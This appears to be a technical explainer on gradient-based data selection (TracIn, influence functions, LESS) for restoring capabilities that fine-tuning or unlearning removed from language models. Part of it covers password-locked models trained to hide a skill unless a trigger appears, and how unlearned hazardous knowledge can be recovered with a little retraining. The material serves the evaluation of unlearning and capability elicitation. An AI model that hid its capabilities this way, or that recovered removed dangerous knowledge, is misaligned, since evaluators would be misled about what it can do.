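# Gradient-similarity data selection for restoring capabilities removed by fine-tuning

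## What does it mean to remove a capability by fine-tuning and to restore it?

Gradient-similarity data selection is a family of methods for choosing what to train a neural network on. The methods are meant to pick, from a large collection of examples, the ones that will most improve the network at a particular task when only a few can be used. They compute the direction in which each example would change the network's weights, compare it with the direction that would improve performance on the task, and keep the examples for which the two directions are similar.

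These methods can be used on language models that have lost an ability. A model that did arithmetic well can stop doing so after further training on something else, or after training meant to remove the ability. Sometimes a short extra round of training on a few sums restores it. We then want to know which few examples restore the ability, and what its return reveals about the state of the model between the two rounds of training.

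### Loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model holds billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and uses them to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts that example. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, so a confident right prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, over and over:

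$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Fine-tuning is this same procedure on a model that has already gone through its main training (pretraining), usually with a much smaller dataset and for a specific purpose.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two factors contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

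The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term that preserves abilities the new data do not use. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical questions, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. LoRA does not prevent such forgetting. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B to classify legal provisions, and the model's scores fell to zero on all three of their benchmarks that require a written solution, one in mathematics and two in programming.

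### Removing a capability on purpose

That damage was accidental, but researchers also remove capabilities deliberately, sometimes to build test cases and sometimes because a model has absorbed private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Removing such material is called unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. It uses a forget set, which contains the data whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, which contains data whose effect should be kept. Most methods fine-tune on the forget set itself, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes, but they use it in quite different ways.

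The simplest way to make a model worse at coding is to train it on bad code. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to reproduce the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model, except when the prompt contained a password. The password serves only to let the experimenters confirm that the model still has the capability.

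**Gradient ascent and gradient difference.** Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the update on the forget set, so that the loss there goes up and the forgotten text becomes improbable. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss as

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

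and setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back pure ascent. The trouble with ascent is that a negative logarithm has no ceiling. The update keeps pushing long after the text has become improbable, and it can wreck the rest of the model in the process.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO).** *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a drop-in fix. The idea comes from preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. NPO keeps only the worse answer, and the forget-set text plays that role. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives this text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

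$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

with $\beta$ a smoothing constant. Differentiating it yields the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes improbable, so the push dies away. Like ascent, NPO changes output probabilities, and the probability that it takes from one wording has to go somewhere. In their survey of unlearning, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, report that much of it goes to paraphrases of the same content.

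**Disturbing internal activations (RMU).** Representation Misdirection for Unlearning works on the numbers that the network computes between its layers. At one chosen layer it drives the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. In slightly simplified notation, the loss that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives is

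$$\left\| h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \gamma \left\| h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \right\|^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $u$ a random direction, $c$ the length of the vector to aim at and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping the rest intact. The direction stays fixed during training. A variant that *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes adapts $c$ to the size of the model's own activations.

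One way to remove knowledge is to train the model on wrong answers. For each multiple-choice question in the forget set, Deeb and Roger wrote out every incorrect option as a plain statement and trained the model on those statements in the normal way. This lowers the probability of the right answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of the wrong ones. In their tests, this method reduced accuracy less than RMU or gradient difference did.

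These objectives all score a model on its outputs, except RMU, which scores its activations at one layer. None includes a term that measures whether the weights still contain the material.

### Hidden and erased capabilities

A removed capability can be either hidden or erased. It is hidden if the weights still support it and a suitable prompt or a little training brings it out. It is erased if the weights no longer support it, so the model would have to learn it again.

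Deeb and Roger define erasure of a single fact as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and someone had trained a model and unlearned the date in the same way, the final weights should differ from those in the 1948 case only by the ordinary randomness of training, provided the unlearning removes the date. This definition works for facts that nobody could guess from other facts. It applies much less well to a skill like coding, where practice on some problems helps with others, and Deeb and Roger say that their test does not cover such skills.

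A broader standard compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained from scratch without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the families of gradient-based methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to that reference. For large models, the comparison is mostly theoretical because a second pretraining run is so expensive.

After removal, a model may score low on an accuracy test because the information is gone or because something now prevents the model from using it to answer. The test can't distinguish these conditions because it records only the model's answers to certain prompts. Finding a prompt that works would show that the model still has the capability. But as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since an undiscovered prompt might work.

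Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, which let them control what it had seen. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all of them right when they did this at step 150, and 96% when they waited until the end of the new training. The model couldn't have inferred these answers from facts about other invented people, so they must have been in the weights all along. The fall was measured on the first token of each answer and the recovery on the whole answer, which is a harder test. Half of the old questions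 is a very large training set, so the experiment doesn't show how few examples would have been enough.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which recall partly returned without any old examples. They pretrained a model on two groups of fictional people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined without recovering again. An evaluator's conclusion about whether the model had lost this recall would therefore have depended on when during fine-tuning they tested it.

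The paper explains the curve with a much smaller network that reproduces it. A gradient step on one fact also moves the internal representation of every similar fact. When the updates from the new facts all point in the same direction, the representations of the old facts shift together towards the new answers, and the new answers outscore the old ones. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, and even at the curve's lowest point, the correct answer for most of them still ranks first among the answers in that fact's group. The later decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do not reverse. A single drop in accuracy can therefore be part loss of access and part real loss, and some facts may be hidden while others in the same model are erased.

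### The restoration problem

The restoration problem starts with a model that has had a capability removed, a few target examples that show the capability, a large candidate pool of other training examples, and a budget of $B$ examples. The goal is to choose at most $B$ examples from the pool so that fine-tuning the model on them restores as much of the capability as possible, as measured on separate test questions. For arithmetic, there might be ten worked sums as targets, a pool of 10,000 assorted questions with answers, and a budget of 100. There are more than $10^{241}$ ways to pick 100 examples out of 10,000, so trying every subset is infeasible, and a workable method has to predict how useful an example will be before training on it.

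The test questions must be separate from the training set. If the training set contains the answers, a good score after retraining is no evidence that the model knew them before. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar point about prompts, remarking that one containing a French–English dictionary would not show that a model can translate French words, because the prompt supplies the capability. With arbitrary facts, the solution is to retrain on one part of the forget set and test on another, as Deeb and Roger do. With skills, separate test questions are less conclusive, because training on some examples can teach a model to solve others. The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on the number of training examples. A hundred sums are unlikely to teach arithmetic to a model that can't do it, but a hundred thousand might.

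### Two measures of recovery

Let $a_0$ be the accuracy before removal, $a_1$ the accuracy after it, and $a_2$ the accuracy after restoration. Two measures are in use:

$$\text{share of the lost gap} = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{a_0 - a_1}, \qquad \text{ratio to the original} = \frac{a_2}{a_0}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% before removal, 30% after it and 70% after restoration. It has regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, so the share of the gap recovered is 80%. The ratio of the restored score to the original score is 70/80, or 87.5%. The ratio is higher because it also counts the 30 points the model never lost. Because of those points, the ratio was already 37.5% before restoration.

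A repaired model's share of the original score can be much higher than the share of the loss it has recovered. Tang and colleagues report that their repair method reaches 93.4% of the original models' average score on general benchmarks. Their reported averages were 60.2 for the original models, 49.6 for the damaged ones and 56.2 for the repaired ones. The damaged models were already at 82% of the original score, and the repair closed about 62% of the gap. Deeb and Roger also use a ratio, but they divide by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, which accounts for what the retraining would have added anyway.

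Abro and Tahir measure recovery as the share of the lost performance that is regained, which is less reliable when the loss is small. If a score falls from 80% to 77% and returns to 79%, two thirds of the loss counts as recovered, though the two-point gain could be noise. They count a benchmark as damaged only if its score fell by at least three points, about three times the drift they measured between identical runs.

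Chance accuracy complicates both measures. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%, which gives a ratio of 31% in the example above. Subtracting 25 points from every score lowers the ratio from 87.5% to 82% but leaves the share of the gap at 80%, since the constant cancels out of the differences. A "recovery" to a score below chance means little, and the practical threshold can be somewhat higher than chance. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen their random birthdays, its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. Some of the excess over 25% probably comes from sampling noise and from reporting the best of several runs, but a restored model still has to score higher than that to show recovery. A score far below chance is also suspect, because a model must have some information about the right answer to avoid it so reliably. For questions with open answers,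 such as a full date or a working program, chance is close to zero and mostly doesn't affect the measures.

### Testing a removal and repairing damage

People who test whether a removal worked want to know if the capability was only hidden. If training on a small set of examples without the test answers restores much of the capability, that is strong evidence that it was. A small recovery is much weaker evidence that the capability is gone, because the tester may have trained on the wrong examples. Better data selection is valuable to them mainly because it makes a failure to restore the capability more informative.

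The distinction matters less to people repairing accidental damage. If a medical model has lost its arithmetic, it hardly matters whether the repair uncovers the old skill or teaches it again, as long as it takes little effort. Unlike testers, however, they must also preserve the model's medical skill. Going back to the original weights would restore the arithmetic completely but discard the fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir therefore report several numbers for their method, which filters the weight changes and uses no training data. On average, it recovered 80.9% of the performance lost on damaged benchmarks, kept 73.1% of the incidental gains on others, and retained 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Training on selected data needs to be compared with repairs of this kind.

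## How can a gradient predict which training example will help?

The gradients of the loss on a candidate and on the target example are enough to estimate how much one small training step on the candidate would change the target loss.

### One training step

Let $z$ be a candidate and $z'$ a target example, such as a worked sum. If the weights move from $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta$, Taylor's theorem gives the new loss on the target:

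$$\ell(\theta+\Delta; z') = \ell(\theta; z') + \nabla\ell(\theta; z')\cdot\Delta + \text{terms of order } \|\Delta\|^2$$

The dot product multiplies the slope for each weight by the distance that weight moved, then adds up the results. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the gradient update to one example or a small batch at a time, a step on the candidate moves the weights by $\Delta = -\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z)$. Putting this into the expansion and dropping the higher-order terms leaves

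$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}; z') - \ell(\theta; z') \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta; z)$$

The predicted change in the target's loss is minus the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. Training on the candidate should help with the target if the inner product is positive and hurt if it is negative. The estimate needs one gradient for each example and no training. With ten targets, we can average their gradients first because the inner product is linear.

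Take a network with only two weights, a target gradient of (1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Candidate | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 2) | Predicted change in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −0.04 |
| B | (10, −4) | 2 | −0.02 |
| C | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | −0.015 |

A is the best choice for a single step. B beats C even though it pushes the second weight the wrong way, because its gradient is sixteen times as long and the gain on the first weight outweighs the harm. C points in exactly the same direction as the target gradient and comes last only because it is short. (The selection method LESS compares angles instead, which would put C first.)

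Long gradients also make the estimate less reliable, because they produce long steps and the formula ignores curvature. Suppose the target loss curves upwards at a rate of 4 in every direction, which adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,\|\Delta\|^2$ to the change in loss. For A the extra term is 0.001, which is negligible. For B it is 0.023, so the loss rises by about 0.003 when the formula predicted a fall of 0.02. A smaller learning rate would fix this, because the curvature term shrinks with the square of the rate, faster than the linear term, which shrinks in proportion to the rate.

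### From one step to a training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, extended the estimate to a whole training run and named the method TracIn. In its ideal form, we would measure the target loss before and after every step and credit the difference to the example used in that step. The credits of all the examples then add up to the total fall in the target loss over the run. Doing this for every step is impractical, so the usable version replaces each difference by the first-order estimate and evaluates it only at checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals:

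$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i} \eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_i; z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_i; z')$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ the learning rate around it. The sum can change the ranking. If the target gradient in the example above has become (0, 1) by a second checkpoint and the candidates' gradients have stayed the same, the inner products there are 1 for A, −4 for B and 0.6 for C. Over both checkpoints the totals are 5, −2 and 2.1, and B now counts as harmful.

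Garima and colleagues tested the first-order step on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Over all training steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence for the one-step formula in a network of 240,000 weights, but it doesn't show that the sum over a few checkpoints is equally accurate. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names the use of selected checkpoints as a possible source of error. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. Late in training the gradients are tiny, and scores from the final model alone can be noisy.

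TracIn's main evaluation is weaker evidence for data selection than it looks, because it only measures each image's influence on itself. The researchers gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a wrong label and ranked all the images by this self-influence. TracIn placed over 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of the ranking, and two rival methods placed under half of them there. An example's inner product with itself is the squared length of its gradient, so the test shows that mislabelled images tend to have long gradients. It doesn't show whether the inner product of two different examples predicts that one will help with the other.

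Restoration also applies the formula to examples that were never part of the original run. For these, Garima and colleagues interpret the score as the effect the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Using the scores to choose data for a run that hasn't started is circular, because the scores depend on the run's later checkpoints, which depend on the data we choose. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point this out in *LESS* and get around it with a short preliminary run on random candidates.

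### Reweighting an example in a trained model

An older estimate starts from the end of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into machine learning from robust statistics, the study of how much single data points can distort a result. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimize again:

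$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta; z)$$

At the new minimum the gradient of this whole expression is zero. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero. Expanding around the old minimum and keeping only terms of first order in $\varepsilon$ therefore gives

$$0 \approx H\,(\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

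where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the shift in the weights and taking its dot product with the target gradient yields the influence function:

$$\ell(\hat\theta_\varepsilon; z') - \ell(\hat\theta; z') \approx -\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

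Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum, and that training has reached it.

The formula differs from the one-step estimate by the factor $H^{-1}$, which accounts for how the rest of the training data limit movement in the weights. Moving the weights in a direction where the average loss curves steeply would raise the loss on other examples a lot, so the new minimum shifts little in that direction. For candidates A, B and C, suppose the average loss curves at a rate of 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second. Multiplying the target gradient (1, 2) by $H^{-1}$ gives (1, 0.5), and the scores become 2.5 for A, 8 for B and 0.6 for C. B now scores highest because the other data limit movement more along the second weight, where B does its harm, than along the first.

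Koh and Liang show the same effect in a model trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. Every training image of a 7 appears to help with a test image of a 7 when the Hessian is left out, but many of those images turn out to be harmful once it is included.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes TracIn as holding the training set fixed and tracking how the weights change during training. Influence functions instead estimate how the final weights would change if the training set were different. The two methods can give very different scores to duplicates. If a training set contains the same arithmetic problem twice, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so its influence by deletion is close to zero, but TracIn scores both copies by the progress made when training on them.

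Restoration resembles TracIn's setting more closely. It starts from given weights, takes a limited number of steps and usually stops long before reaching a new minimum of the loss on all the old data. An unlearned model is also unlikely to be at a minimum of its original training loss, because methods such as gradient ascent deliberately increase the loss on part of that data.

The influence formula does say something about unlearning itself. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, work out where the weights should go if the forget set, a share $\rho$ of the data, had been absent. To first order the shift is

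$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F$$

with $L_F$ the loss on the forget set and $H_R$ the Hessian on the retain set. Gradient ascent moves along $\nabla L_F$ without the factor $H_R^{-1}$. From its very first step, then, it is generally not heading for the weights that retraining would produce.

### Making the estimates affordable

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which is too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid both by computing only the Hessian's product with a vector, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They solve for $s = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z')$ once per target, then score each candidate by the dot product of its gradient with $s$.

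One way to find $s$ is LiSSA, which builds up the inverse from repeated products. It uses the matrix version of the series $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$, whose running totals for $h = 0.5$ are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Each round estimates the Hessian from a small random batch of data. Accurate answers often take thousands of rounds, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025).

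Neural networks also break the assumption of convexity. Their Hessians can have directions of zero or negative curvature, for which the inverse is undefined or misleading. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, an approximation whose curvature is never negative for common losses, and add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This addition, called damping, makes the matrix invertible and limits how far the estimated weights can move.

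EK-FAC, a method designed for large networks, approximates each layer's block of $G$ separately, using a structured product of two small matrices. One matrix describes the inputs to the layer, and the other describes the gradients at its output. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full block would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. The product form gives inaccurate curvature in individual directions, so EK-FAC re-estimates those values from data.

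TracIn needs no Hessian, but storing gradients is still a problem. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, and a candidate pool of 10,000 examples would need 140 terabytes for each checkpoint. Random projection shrinks the gradients while roughly preserving their inner products. Draw a matrix $P$ with $d$ rows and one column per weight, filled with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance $1/d$. On average $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix, so for any two gradients $a$ and $b$

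$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Pa)\cdot(Pb)\right] = a^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[P^{\top}P]\,b = a\cdot b$$

We can then store the short vectors $Pa$ and discard the gradients. Xia and colleagues first use LoRA to cut the gradients to under 2% of the model's size, then project each one to 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the vectors for the same pool take up about 160 megabytes per checkpoint.

The drawback is random error in the estimated cosine of the angle between two gradients. When the gradients are nearly perpendicular, this error has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 at this size. Candidates whose cosines differ by less than that can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

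Garima and colleagues describe another shortcut, which involves no randomness. For a single input to a fully connected layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input $x$ and the gradient at its output, $\delta$. The inner product of two such gradients therefore factors into $(x\cdot x')(\delta\cdot\delta')$. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes about 8,200 multiplications instead of the 16.8 million needed for the direct calculation. The factoring also helps explain what gradient similarity measures. Two examples score highly at a layer when they produce similar activations there and need similar corrections. If the activations are similar but the corrections are opposite, the score is negative.

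### Checking the estimates against retraining

The direct way to check these predictions is to delete a training example, retrain, and compare the actual change in the target loss with the predicted change. Koh and Liang did this for a linear classifier of digits and found a close match. They also tested a small convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, which had a non-convex loss and was not fully trained. The predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images.

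Deleting one example from a large training set usually changes so little that random variation between runs hides it. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) therefore works with many examples at once. Researchers draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, retrain the model on each and record its output $F(S_m)$ on a test question. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the individual scores $\tau(z)$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

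$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\left(\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{z \in S_m}\tau(z)\Big\}_{m=1}^{M},\; \big\{F(S_m)\big\}_{m=1}^{M}\right)$$

It is 1 if the scores rank all the subsets correctly and close to 0 if they carry no information. *LoRIF* (2026), for instance, uses 100 subsets, each containing half of the data.

Chance variation between training runs lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. If this variation has as much variance as the real differences between subsets, perfect predictions reach an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of only 0.71. It also makes scores from different experiments hard to compare. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reduces the problem by retraining several times on each subset with different random seeds, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a statistical correction for it.

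In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a linear model scored 0.341 in one retraining experiment and 0.032 in another. Its scores came from a regression on earlier retraining runs, covered whole groups of examples and used no gradients, so these numbers don't measure how well TracIn or influence functions work. They show that adding up individual scores can fail almost completely, even when those scores come from real retraining.

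The ranking of gradient methods also depends on the setting. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes sampling nearby weights instead of using the Hessian, but this method did worse than EK-FAC on fine-tuning Pythia-14M, a very small language model. On CIFAR-10, all the methods compared scored better as the set of training examples under study got smaller. This is mildly encouraging for restoration, where the training sets are small.

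Retraining a frontier model 100 times is impractical, so *LoRIF* also reports a tail-patch score, which measures how much a little further training on the top-ranked examples improves the model on the test question. The tail-patch score rose with the LDS across all the methods in that paper except one, which compares internal representations and uses no gradients. The tail-patch test is close to the real task in restoration. Even the full LDS takes less compute for restoration than for pretraining, because only a short fine-tuning run has to be repeated.

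### Are influence estimates fragile?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the agreement Koh and Liang had reported between influence estimates and retraining often disappears in other networks. They began with a network so small that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian can't explain these drops, because the exact one was available.

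The larger networks mostly did worse. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network, 0.51 for a somewhat larger one called LeNet and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on the test image. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 scored 0.36 for the image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a median loss. Each figure covers only the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. Ranking those correctly is harder than separating useful examples from useless ones, which is mainly what someone choosing 100 good examples out of 10,000 needs to do.

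On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations fell below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over all the images, without deleting any, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing a single image. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence of how good the estimates are.

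Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that much of the mismatch comes from comparing influence functions with retraining from scratch. Retraining may end in a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a shift from the current one. Damping also keeps the estimated weights close to the current ones. If the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer, which is unrelated to the deleted example. In their experiments, these differences contributed more to the mismatch than the errors from treating the response as linear and solving for $H^{-1}$ inexactly.

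They define a quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta; z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2$$

where $\theta_s$ are the current weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's prediction on training input $x_i$ and $D$ a measure of how far two predictions differ. In other words, the model gets worse on $z$ while its other predictions and its weights stay close to what they were. Bae and colleagues deleted random training images from MNIST and compared the estimated changes in test loss with each alternative. The rank correlations were:

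| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With about 20 deletions per network, the individual values are imprecise, but the contrast between the PBRF and retraining is clear. This contrast only partly answers the criticism. Influence functions are by construction a linear approximation to the PBRF, so the last column confirms that the approximation is good, not that the PBRF is useful. The choice of starting point also can't explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found, because they too retrained from the current weights. Damping and unfinished training could still explain them.

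The PBRF's usefulness depends on the task. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled data, for example, doesn't require predicting the exact result of retraining. Someone repairing a medical model's arithmetic wants a lower loss on sums with other predictions unchanged, which is quite close to what the PBRF describes when its sign is reversed. It fits a tester's case less closely, because the tester's ordinary fine-tuning doesn't keep those other predictions fixed.

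A direction that is correct to first order can also fail in practice. Wu and colleagues altered training images along directions derived from influence functions, hoping that brief training on them would imitate deleting a forget set. The method failed their test in all three repetitions, and the resulting model was further from a retrained model than those produced by two existing unlearning methods. Their experiment deleted random images from a classifier, which is a fairly different task from restoring a skill in a language model.

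The size of the change matters more directly for restoration. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, the error from treating the response as linear rose sharply. Training for several passes on a restoration set of 100 examples moves the weights much further than one small step does, and each example's score doesn't account for what the model has already learned from the other 99.

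## How does LESS choose a small training set?

LESS (Low-rank gradiEnt Similarity Search) adapts TracIn's sum over checkpoints to the way people fine-tune language models. Xia and colleagues designed it in 2024 for instruction tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of requests and good answers. Given a handful of examples of one skill, LESS selects pairs from a general collection to strengthen that skill. Their models had not lost the skill beforehand, but restoration otherwise involves the same selection problem, with target examples, a candidate pool and a budget. Their budget was 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, or about 13,500, which is much larger than a tester would want.

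### The steps in order

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes over the data). After each epoch, save the weights and the running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps of past gradients.
2. At each of these four checkpoints, compute the gradient of every candidate in the pool and convert it into the step that Adam would take on that candidate.
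3. Shorten each of these vectors to 8,192 numbers by random projection, and store the result.
4. Compute the gradients of the target examples at the same checkpoints, project them with the same matrix, and average them within each subtask. In a multilingual test, for example, each language is a subtask.
5. Take the cosine between each candidate's vector and each subtask's average, and add up the cosines over the checkpoints. The candidate's score is its highest total on any subtask.
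6. Rank the pool by score, and train the model on the top 5%.

As a formula, the score of a candidate $z$ is

$$s(z) = \max_{j}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i\,\frac{\bar g_{ij}\cdot\tilde\Gamma_i(z)}{\|\bar g_{ij}\|\,\|\tilde\Gamma_i(z)\|}$$

Here $j$ indexes the subtasks, $i$ indexes the $N = 4$ checkpoints, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during epoch $i$. The vector $\bar g_{ij}$ is the average projected gradient of the target examples in subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$, and $\tilde\Gamma_i(z)$ is the projected Adam step for candidate $z$ at that checkpoint. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors.

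The learning rate falls steadily during training, so a candidate seen early in an epoch causes a larger step than one seen late. Xia and colleagues use the epoch's average learning rate so that a candidate's position in the epoch doesn't affect its score.

### Adam does not follow the gradient

TracIn assumes that training moves the weights straight along the gradient, as SGD does. Language models learn less well with SGD than with Adam. Llama-2-7B, trained on a random quarter of the pool, averaged 44.0 on Xia and colleagues' three benchmarks with SGD and 46.9 with Adam.

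For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the fact that both start at zero, a new gradient $g$ changes them as follows and leads to the step $-\eta\,\Gamma$:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are slightly below 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The predicted change in the target loss becomes $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z')\cdot\Gamma(z)$. The target's gradient measures the slope of the loss, and the model never takes a step on the target example, so only the candidate's gradient needs converting.

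Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ can reverse a prediction. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the target gradient was (1, 2), and candidates A and B had gradients (2, 1) and (10, −4). Suppose past gradients on the first weight have been large, so that $v$ is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Ignoring the averaging in $m$ and each candidate's own effect on $v$, A's step becomes (0.2, 1) and B's becomes (1, −4). Their inner products with the target gradient are then 2.2 and −7. B looked helpful because of its large gradient on the first weight, which Adam divides by 10.

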